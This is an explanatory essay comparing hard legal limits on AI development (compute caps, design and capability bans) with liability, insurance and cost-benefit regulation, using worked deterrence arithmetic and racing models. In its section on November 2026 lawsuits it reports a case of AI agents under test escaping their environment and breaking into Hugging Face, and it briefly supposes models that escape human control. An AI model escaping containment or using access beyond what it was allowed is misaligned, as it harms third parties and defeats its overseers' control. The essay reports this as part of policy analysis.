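# Hard legal limits on AI development: compute caps and banned model architectures compared with liability and cost-benefit regulation

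## What hard limits and cost-benefit rules are

A hard limit on AI development is a law that forbids building some class of AI system, regardless of whether a particular system would do more good than harm. It may cap the computation that goes into a system or ban certain designs. Under most regulation of risky technology, a company can usually sell a hazardous product if it pays for the injuries that follow, or if a regulator has judged that the benefits exceed the costs. Rules of that kind, unlike a hard limit, let a developer go ahead if it expects a large enough gain.

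The case for hard limits rests on how much harm advanced AI could do. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may come to see advanced AI as a risk to national security, or even to human survival, and may then want the power to stop its development. But a ban also stops systems that would have been harmless and useful.

### Models, chips and FLOP

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple connected units. They learn patterns in data by adjusting the strength of the connections. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's parameters. Its architecture is how its parts connect and how information flows between them. Two models can have the same number of parameters but quite different architectures.

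Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the stage that uses the most computation, they run the model through an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting its parameters slightly at each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by an international group of experts, reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Many of these AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for computer graphics and are very good at doing many multiplications at once. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Some models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which takes extra computation each time.

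Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to produce a model before anyone uses it. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs per second. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, liken the total to the distance a car has traveled. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024).

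A rough formula gives the training compute of a language model without any chip records:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the 6 by counting the operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, which processes the token, takes about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six.

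Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a useful example because Meta published its parameter count (405 billion) and the number of training tokens (15.6 trillion). Their product is 6.3 × 10^24, and six times that is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also the figure *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports. That much computation would take roughly 200,000 A100s a week at full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach.

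Inference needs no backward pass, so it takes less compute per token than training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) approximates it as 2 × parameters × tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, processing 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, one part in 47 billion of the training run. Inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed about 47 trillion tokens, three times as many as it trained on. The size of the machine matters more for a ban. Barnett says that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, and that a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. Proposed caps mostly aim at training because a ban on running a model would have to reach every small cluster able to hold a copy.

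Lawmakers still have to decide what the formula counts. In a mixture-of-experts architecture, each token passes through only part of the network, and the usual convention is to count only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) follows this convention in its comparison of open models. (Llama 3.1 405B is "dense", so every parameter counts.) A harder question is whether to include post-training. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 counting only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds around 1 percent and that developers repeat it many times. The EU's AI Act instead counts every activity that enhances a model before release. The 2024 recommendation is now harder to defend. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) and computation at inference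 have both grown in relative importance.

### Four legal instruments

Lawmakers who worry about a dangerous technology have roughly four tools.

1. Liability: the developer builds what it likes and pays for harm afterwards. Example: criminals use an AI system to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for its losses.
2. Cost-benefit regulation: a regulator compares expected benefits with expected harms and decides accordingly. Example: a US agency estimates the costs and benefits of a proposed safety rule before it adopts the rule.
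3. A trigger threshold: above a set amount of compute, extra duties apply and development stays legal. Example: under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and evaluate the model, and may then carry on.
4. An outright prohibition: nobody may do the thing at all. Example: the treaty drafted by Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute.

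These approaches differ most in who weighs the benefits against the risks, and when. Under liability, the developer weighs its own prospects against the damages it might owe. Under cost-benefit regulation, a public body does the weighing. Under a prohibition, legislators do it once, when they choose where to draw the line, and a developer cannot reopen the question by showing that its own project is worth the risk. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the aim of that threshold as giving the world the most advanced AI it can have without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, which is a cost-benefit judgment of a sort.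 The institute would also let negotiators revise the threshold and make exceptions for things like medical technology. A hard limit can therefore change, but while it stands, it takes no account of the merits of the individual case.

A prohibition also needs more policing. An authority enforcing a cap has to know what is running on large clusters of chips before any harm occurs, while a court hearing a liability claim can wait until someone has been harmed. Barnett notes that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may have little direct use in a regime that relies mainly on liability.

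Hard limits and cost-benefit rules can overlap. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a court in an ordinary negligence case might treat a large amount of training compute as evidence that harm was foreseeable. They also describe a 2024 US proposal that would require developers of high-compute models to get a permit before training. Crossing the compute threshold would trigger a decision about the particular model, though a developer whose application failed would be no better off than under a ban. Other proposals combine the two approaches, with duties that increase with compute and a ban on development in the top tier, subject to narrow exceptions.

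Most of the compute thresholds that governments have adopted are triggers, meaning that a developer who crosses one takes on obligations and may proceed once it has met them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found this pattern in the European regime, the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and the emerging British code. News coverage that speaks of a "limit" of 10^25 FLOP in Europe is therefore misleading. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A trigger at that level would require paperwork and tests for these models, while a cap would ban all of them except any that the law exempted because they predated it.

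### Why lawmakers count computation

Danger is hard to observe in time to act, so lawmakers count FLOP instead, because compute is easy to observe early.

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts. Frontier runs cost millions of dollars or more, so companies plan them carefully, and the formula above requires only the planned sizes of the model and its dataset. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26 FLOP, in 2024 prices. A threshold that high would not cover universities and small firms.

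Outsiders can also check the FLOP count. Cloud companies already bill customers by chip-hours, and an inspector can convert chip-hours into FLOP without seeing the developer's code or data. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European Commission's guidelines include examples of calculating FLOP either from model and data size or from chip-hours. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and one trained for 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips comes to 6.5 × 10^23. A regulator with access to both kinds of record could check one against the other.

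Sastry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing hardware is a physical good that governments can detect, count and keep from particular users. A handful of firms also control the bottlenecks in its supply. Data, algorithms and finished models have none of these properties, since anyone with a copy can make another.

The weakness of compute as a measure of risk is that it is only indirectly linked to harm. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute correlates with loss (the error in a model's predictions), loss with capability, and capability with risk. The link between compute and loss is the strongest. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent.

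A model's abilities change much less regularly as its loss falls. Pistillo and colleagues recount that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and that performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. They may be right, but a regulator usually cares about whether the model can do the dangerous thing, which is also an all-or-nothing question.

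The link between capability and risk is even weaker, because risk also depends on who wants to misuse a system and how well society can defend itself. Small specialized models can be dangerous too. MegaSyn, a drug-design program that no plausible cap on general-purpose models would cover, produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers repurposed it to look for them.

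Hooker (2024) concludes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that existing thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker observes that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over other numbers, and that vague counting rules encourage developers to game them. Much of the essay's evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion.

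This evidence is weaker than it looks, because parameter count alone does not determine training compute. In the *UberWeb* comparison, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens used 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, while a model twice its size trained on 15 trillion tokens used 7.2 × 10^23. A small model that outperforms a larger one may therefore have done so because it trained for longer. Hooker is still right that better data and methods lower the compute a given ability requires, and that extra computation at inference can raise a model's abilities without adding to its training compute.

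Heim and Koessler accept most of the diagnosis. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and defend it only as an inexpensive initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They argue that, in general, stricter requirements should rest on more precise measures, and that crude measures should trigger only mild and reversible ones. Supporters of a compute cap have to address this principle, because a cap attaches the strictest possible requirement to a crude measure.

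The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would rather limit capabilities directly, but it argues that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. It therefore prefers a crude measure that can be applied before training, even though a later one would be more precise. The strength of this argument depends on how much worse it is to allow one catastrophic model than to forbid many harmless ones, and the two camps make very different guesses about that.

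### Limits on compute, on design and on capability

A legislature that wants to prevent AI that can do AI research without human help could ban training above a set number of FLOP. It could ban a design it considers the source of the danger, such as a model that does its long reasoning in internal numbers no person can read. Or it could ban building any model capable of such research, whatever its design or training compute.

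Inspectors can check compliance with the compute rule from chip records. A design rule requires more intrusive inspection, because somebody has to examine the architecture, which companies guard as a trade secret, and decide whether the ban covers it. The wording of the ban matters because some design features have little effect on performance. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth in their networks by a factor of up to 40 while holding the number of parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent. Developers could comply with a law about such proportions with almost no loss of performance, so it would hardly restrain what their models can do. A useful design rule has to target a feature that matters for safety, and developers will often want to keep such a feature because it helps performance.

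A capability rule addresses the actual concern directly, and leading companies already use capability thresholds in their voluntary safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which trigger stronger security and deployment controls. But capability is an awkward basis for a ban. Pistillo and colleagues note that no standard test exists, that evaluators can show an ability is present far more easily than they can show it is absent, and that a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests that determine compliance. The timing problem also applies here, because an inspector can find a forbidden ability only in a model that already exists. Barnett doubts that a government could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

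## Why liability may not stop a developer who expects a very large payoff

Liability leaves the decision to the person who knows the project best and makes that person pay for any damage, so no official has to study the project. If a chemical plant has a 1 percent chance of an explosion that would do $10 million of damage, and the owner must pay for it, the risk adds $100,000 to the plant's expected cost. The owner will build the plant only if it earns enough to cover that. The owner will also buy a $20,000 safety valve that halves the risk, because the valve saves $50,000 in expected damages.

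All of this assumes that the owner has $10 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes defendants who are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the full damages a court could award. It shows that someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since $30,000 is the most anyone can collect. Similarly, an electric company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and may then spend too little on safety.

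### What the firm compares

A firm deciding whether to build a risky AI system will go ahead if

(1 − p) × V > p × min(H, A)

where p is the chance of disaster, V is the payoff if there is no disaster, H is the harm a disaster would do, and A is the value of everything the firm can lose. The expression min(H, A) means the smaller of the two. This simplifies a condition in Shavell's article by leaving out the cost of precautions and assuming that a disaster wipes out the payoff. It also assumes strict liability (the firm pays even if it was careful), a lawsuit after every disaster, and a firm that cares only about its average result.

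Suppose the payoff V is $0.5 trillion and the harm H is $50 trillion, a little under half of what the world economy produces in a year. Suppose also that the firm's value A is $1.75 trillion, about what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was worth at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026. The firm goes ahead as long as the probability of harm p is below V / (V + A), which is 0.5 / 2.25, or about 22 percent. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would go ahead only if p were below 0.5 / 50.5, or about 1 percent.

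At a 10 percent chance of disaster, for instance, the firm expects to gain $450 billion and lose $175 billion, so it builds, even though the expected harm to everyone is $5 trillion. Once H is larger than A, a worse disaster does not change the firm's decision, so a $500 trillion catastrophe deters it no more than a $50 trillion one.

The size of the payoff matters a great deal:

| Payoff if all goes well | Firm stops when p passes | It would stop here if it paid for all the harm |
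|---|---|---|
| $0.1 trillion | 5% | 0.2% |
| $0.5 trillion | 22% | 1% |
| $3 trillion | 63% | 6% |
| $10 trillion | 85% | 17% |

The larger payoffs in the table are not absurd by the industry's own standards. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has advertised a total market of $30 trillion. That is potential revenue for a whole industry, and no firm would keep it all as profit, but a developer that hoped to keep a tenth would fall in the table's third row.

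The cap on losses also distorts spending on safety. Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of disaster from 5 to 4 percent. To the firm in the main example, that reduction is worth 1 percent of V + A, or $22.5 billion. To a firm that had to pay for all the harm, it would be worth $505 billion. The firm in the example will therefore turn down a $30 billion safety program whose benefits are many times its cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), objects to treating AI risk as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers build. That is surely right, and it makes underspending on safety a more important problem.

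The 1 percent figure may be too strict, because customers and patients may gain far more from a system than its developer earns. If the gain to society were $5 trillion, society would want the firm to stop at 9 percent, still well below the 22 percent at which the firm would stop. Above about $14 trillion, the firm would be more cautious than society should want. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the size of the benefits, and estimating them is the hard part of any society-wide cost-benefit test.

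The example also overstates how well liability deters. A share price already includes some of the profit that investors expect from future models, so a developer that stops will lose part of its value at once. If the $1.75 trillion already includes the whole $0.5 trillion payoff, a developer that stops keeps only $1.25 trillion, and it will go ahead at any risk below 29 percent.

### Harms that no court can punish

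If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. Liability law would therefore not affect the owners' choice, though the 22 percent figure might still describe it, because they would lose everything too.

Courts may also fail to hold a developer liable for less extreme disasters. Victims may be unable to show which company's model a criminal used, or the harm may be spread across so many people that none of them sues. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability looks better when private parties know more about the risk than officials do, and it costs less to run. Regulation looks better when those who cause harm may be unable to pay or may never be sued.

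For frontier AI, the last two considerations are about as strong as they could be. The first is less clear than usual, because developers know more than regulators about their own models but do not understand them well. An earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators lack knowledge and liability is a weaker deterrent when firms escape being sued or cannot pay.

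Ordinary safety regulation does not fully solve this problem, though. Shavell's 1986 article points out that requiring certain precautions makes an activity safer, but a firm that complies still does not bear the expected losses that remain. The firm therefore has too strong an incentive to engage in the activity at all, a choice that a hard limit restricts directly.

Liability also deters only people who want to avoid ruin, and some AI leaders have spoken openly about the possibility of ruin. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), from a November 2026 lawsuit, quotes Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, as saying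 in 2015 that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also reports that Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

Opponents chose these quotations, and one is more than ten years old. Amodei's 25 percent also refers to the future of AI as a whole, not to p for any one model. Still, it is higher than the 22 percent at which the firm in the example would stop. Damages would do little to deter a leader who has already accepted a serious chance of losing everything. A leader who believed p was 25 percent would need a payoff of only about $580 billion to go ahead, and less if the leader also cared about curing diseases or a place in history.

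### A rival who would build it anyway

A firm that stops may still suffer the disaster if a competitor builds the same system, and it also loses the payoff. The formula leaves out this risk because it treats stopping as safe.

Let r be the chance that the rival's version causes a disaster bad enough to destroy the firm too, and assume that the firm can head off the rival by building first. It then goes ahead if

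(1 − p) × V > (p − r) × A

With the same V and A and an r of 20 percent, the firm builds at any risk below 38 percent. Its reasoning can be sound, because if somebody is certain to build the system, everyone is better off if the safest developer does it. But several developers can each believe they are the safest, and at most one of them is right.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how a race to build AI affects safety. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

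Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − d, which is worth about s − d to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e) to the second team, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team will overtake whenever s is greater than d / e, so the leader can't go above that level and stay ahead. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.1, the leader can be completely safe.

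The model is crude, since real safety work does not always slow a company down and real companies can see a disaster coming and change course. But it shows how teams that all prefer a safe outcome can choose a very dangerous one. Armstrong and colleagues also found that having more teams can increase the danger and, surprisingly, so can better information about rivals.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but also that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* similarly argues that if the United States paused and China did not, the danger might come from Chinese models instead.

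There is some evidence that developers care about more than their expected payoff. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company put off a training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model act in line with human intentions), although no particular incident had forced it to. A firm that cared only about its expected payoff might not have done that. But six weeks is a small sacrifice, and Amodei still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He also asked for a law that would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements. A worried company in a race would be expected to want such a law, because it would bind competitors too.

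Companies can't easily agree on a shared limit among themselves, partly because of liability. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September 2026 lawsuit accused the four developers of illegally coordinating to slow AI down, at the possible expense of paying subscribers. Whatever the merits of that case, a company may face damages for agreeing with its rivals to be careful. A law that imposed the same limit on all of them would not create that problem.

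### Can better liability rules close the gap?

Law professor Gabriel Weil made the best-known attempt to make liability work for catastrophic risks in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil notes that courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, but can collect them for smaller accidents that might have become catastrophes. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in those cases to charge the developer for the larger risk it took, even if it did not act maliciously or recklessly.

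Suppose the project in the running example has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The firm could not pay $48.25 trillion of the $50 trillion in harm, so the expected harm it escapes paying for is about $480 billion. A court has to recover that amount, on average, from warning accidents. If half of all such projects produce a warning accident, the award should be about $970 billion, which the firm can pay. If only a tenth do, the award should be $4.8 trillion, which again leaves the firm judgment-proof.

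An award that large would at least bankrupt the firm. If it also ended the project, the firm would stop once the combined chance of a warning accident and a catastrophe passed 22 percent. With a 10 percent chance of a warning accident, it would stop at a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. For it to stop at a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, a warning accident would have to be about 21 times as likely as a catastrophe.

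Weil's proposal could do a lot of good if AI fails in small ways before it fails in large ones, but it does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without warning. It would also give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents. American constitutional law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. Under that limit, an accident that did $100 million of damage could bring punitive damages of around $900 million, or 0.05 percent of what the firm in the example is worth.

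Compulsory insurance looks better in theory. If the firm must insure against the full $50 trillion, an insurer that knows the probability p of that loss will charge p × $50 trillion. At a 1 percent risk the premium is $500 billion, which equals the whole payoff, so the firm stops at almost exactly the right level of risk. Governments already require insurance or minimum assets for ordinary dangers, including driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking (Shavell 2005).

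However, nobody sells $50 trillion of insurance. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). If insurers could provide $500 billion of cover and the law required the firm to buy it, the firm would stop at 18 percent instead of 22 percent.

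A legislature could insist on full cover anyway, or require developers to hold $50 trillion in assets. No company could comply, so either rule would amount to a ban. Shavell's 1986 article criticizes asset requirements because they shut out people who could pay for the expected harm of an activity but not for the worst case. The same criticism applies to a compute cap.

Insurance also weakens the motive to be careful unless the insurer can see how careful the firm is. In Shavell's model, a fully insured firm takes no precautions if its insurer cannot observe them. Insurers can check a factory for sprinklers much more easily than they can tell whether a developer has trained a model with enough care. They also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

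The remaining option is to hold the people who run and own the companies liable. Florida's Attorney General is already trying to hold OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct" in a suit over harm to users of ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

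Adding $100 billion of executives' wealth to the firm's $1.75 trillion would make little difference to victims, and it would lower the firm's stopping point only from 22 to 21 percent. But executives make the decision, so what they personally stand to gain or lose matters more. An executive who owns 1 percent of the firm and stands to gain $5 billion or lose $17.5 billion also stops at 22 percent. If $10 billion of the executive's private fortune is also at risk, the stopping point falls to 15 percent.

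Making shareholders pay would be a stronger deterrent. If courts could reach another $10 trillion of their wealth, the owners as a group would want to stop at a 4 percent risk. But shareholders would then have a strong reason to sell their shares to people with little to lose, and limited liability is a long-established rule that would be hard to undo for one industry.

Unlike damages, prison can deter a person who has no money left. Shavell recommends considering criminal penalties when people have too few assets for liability to deter them. Such penalties could well prevent reckless behavior that leads to medium-sized disasters, but they probably would not deter someone who already accepts a real chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

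### Two lawsuits in November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its safety practices, and put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

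The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Each case against a developer has to fit a legal theory like these, because no statute directly makes developers liable for AI disasters.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count differently, for example by treating each misled user as a separate violation. Even then, the penalties would match the $500 billion payoff in the example only if the state proved 100 million violations by each defendant, which is more than twice the population of California.

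The state also asks for restitution and for any profits that came from the violations. Taking the profits lowers V, so it can deter a firm that could never pay for H. A firm that expected to lose the entire payoff would have no financial reason to take any risk. The difficulty is proving which profits came from a badly run test.

California is seeking court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, though the allegations remain unproved. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards.

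OpenAI could easily afford to pay for the damage at Hugging Face, so the cap on its losses cannot explain why its precautions failed, and the case does not really confirm the judgment-proof theory. If California is right about the facts, better explanations are that the company expected little legal trouble from its experiments or did not know what was happening in them. The state says that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. Both explanations match problems in Shavell's 1984 list, the first escaping suit and the second poor knowledge. They suggest that liability can fail well before the harm exceeds what a company can pay.

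The other lawsuit, filed on November 12 under the same Unfair Competition Law, goes much further. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits are asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) and the development of superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

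The plaintiffs are asking for an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. Their argument depends on harms so large that no payment could make up for them, and they cite Anthropic's warning about insurance as evidence. If they won, a judge would have created something close to a hard limit without a vote by any legislature, and it would bind only the companies they sued. Other developers, including those in other countries, could carry on. An injunction is therefore a poor answer to the racing problem, even if it is reasonable for a nonprofit to ask for one.

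The case could also leave regulators knowing less about the risks of AI. The plaintiffs base much of their argument on the companies' public warnings, and if such warnings help opponents win, lawyers will advise executives to say less.

### A fine as the price of breaking a ban

Making the activity illegal does not by itself change this arithmetic. Suppose a legislature bans the project in the running example and sets a fine of $10 billion, with certain detection. The fine reduces the payoff from $500 billion to $490 billion, which lowers the firm's stopping point from 22.2 to 21.9 percent.

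To deter a firm that is confident its system is safe, the fine would have to exceed the $500 billion payoff. If the authorities detect only half of all violations, it would have to exceed $1 trillion. If they detect fewer than 22 percent, no fine is large enough, because the gamble would be worth taking even if getting caught meant losing everything the firm owned, including the new profits. Statutory fines for AI companies are far smaller than these amounts.

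A fine can also change how people see the behavior it penalizes. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a study of ten day-care centers in Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for late pickups. Late pickups at those six centers roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra child care. A huge fine would not feel like a fee for a service to an AI company, but the company would find it even easier than the parents did to treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

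If the only penalty for breaking a ban is a fine, a developer who expects a large enough payoff will break the ban and pay the fine. To stop that developer, the authorities need to be able to shut down the project, seize the chips, take the resulting model or imprison the people responsible.

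## What a cost-benefit test says about extreme risks

A regulator can count harms that a developer would never have to pay for, and can act before they occur. At its best, cost-benefit regulation would fix most of the problems with liability without restricting harmless systems.

### How a US agency weighs a rule

The White House has required cost-benefit analysis of most major federal regulations since the early 1980s. The main requirements now come from Executive Order 12866, issued by President Clinton in 1993. An agency that wants to adopt an economically significant regulation, such as one that will affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, must estimate its costs and benefits and send the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's budget office.

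The order is still in use. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) lists the regulations awaiting review in July 2026, and *Reforming regulation* (Leiserson, 2026) describes the requirement as current in October. The Trump White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extends the order to agencies that were historically independent of the president. Another order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one, according to Americans for Prosperity's *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*. An agency would therefore have to find ten things to deregulate before it could issue even an excellent AI safety rule.

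Circular A-4 is the US government's manual for cost-benefit analysis. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in 2023, but the Trump administration restored it in January 2025 (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). Agencies convert effects, including deaths, into dollars where they can. For deaths, they use the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or how much extra they must be paid to accept a slightly higher risk. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million (Shulman and Thornley, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*). At that value, a rule that cut the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 330 million Americans would save about 3,300 lives, worth $39 billion.

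Agencies then discount future effects, usually at 3 and 7 percent a year. A dollar of harm ten years away counts as 74 cents at 3 percent and 51 cents at 7 percent. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should also focus on costs and benefits to people in the United States and report foreign effects separately. The main estimate for a global catastrophe would therefore leave out about 96 percent of the potential victims.

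The order binds agencies but not Congress, which can ban an activity without any analysis. Because the order applies to regulations and not to technologies, an agency that wants to stop an AI system has to show that stopping it will do more good than harm, but the developer does not have to show the same about the system itself.

### Charging for risk or capping it

An agency that has done the analysis could act on it by charging developers for the risk, perhaps through a tax on training compute, and letting them decide how much to train. Or it could set a limit. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when each approach does better. If the regulator knew everything, the two would give the same result. The difference comes from what it does not know about costs:

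Δ ≈ σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

Here Δ is the expected advantage, in money, of setting a price rather than a quantity. The quantity is the amount of something desirable, such as clean air or, for AI, restraint in training. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit curve, or how fast the value of one more unit of restraint changes as restraint increases. It is negative because the first units do the most good. C″ is the slope of the marginal cost curve, which is positive because each unit costs more than the last. σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of marginal cost.

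The second term in the formula is the advantage of flexibility. If restraint turns out to be more expensive than the regulator expected, developers facing a price will provide less of it, which saves money. The first term is the disadvantage, since with a price the regulator doesn't know how much restraint it will get.

Suppose σ² and C″ both equal 1. If B″ is −4, then Δ is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, and the regulator should fix the quantity. If B″ is −0.5, then Δ is −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25, and a price is better. In general, a fixed quantity is better when the benefit curve bends more sharply than the cost curve.

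That is a good argument for a cap if the danger rises steeply at some point. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. It is better to order the planes than to offer airlines a price per flight, which would be efficient but might attract too few planes. Similarly, suppose AI systems trained on more than 10^27 FLOP could escape human control and smaller ones could not. A tax meant to keep developers below that level would fail if one of them expected much larger profits than the regulator had guessed, but a well-enforced cap would still keep that developer below it.

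But nobody knows where such a point lies, which weakens the argument. Suppose the regulator thinks the point is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 × 10^27 and 11 × 10^27 FLOP. Each additional 10^27 FLOP in that range then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The expected harm rises in a straight line, so B″ is zero and Δ is +0.5. Weitzman does not discuss this case, but the formula now favors a price.

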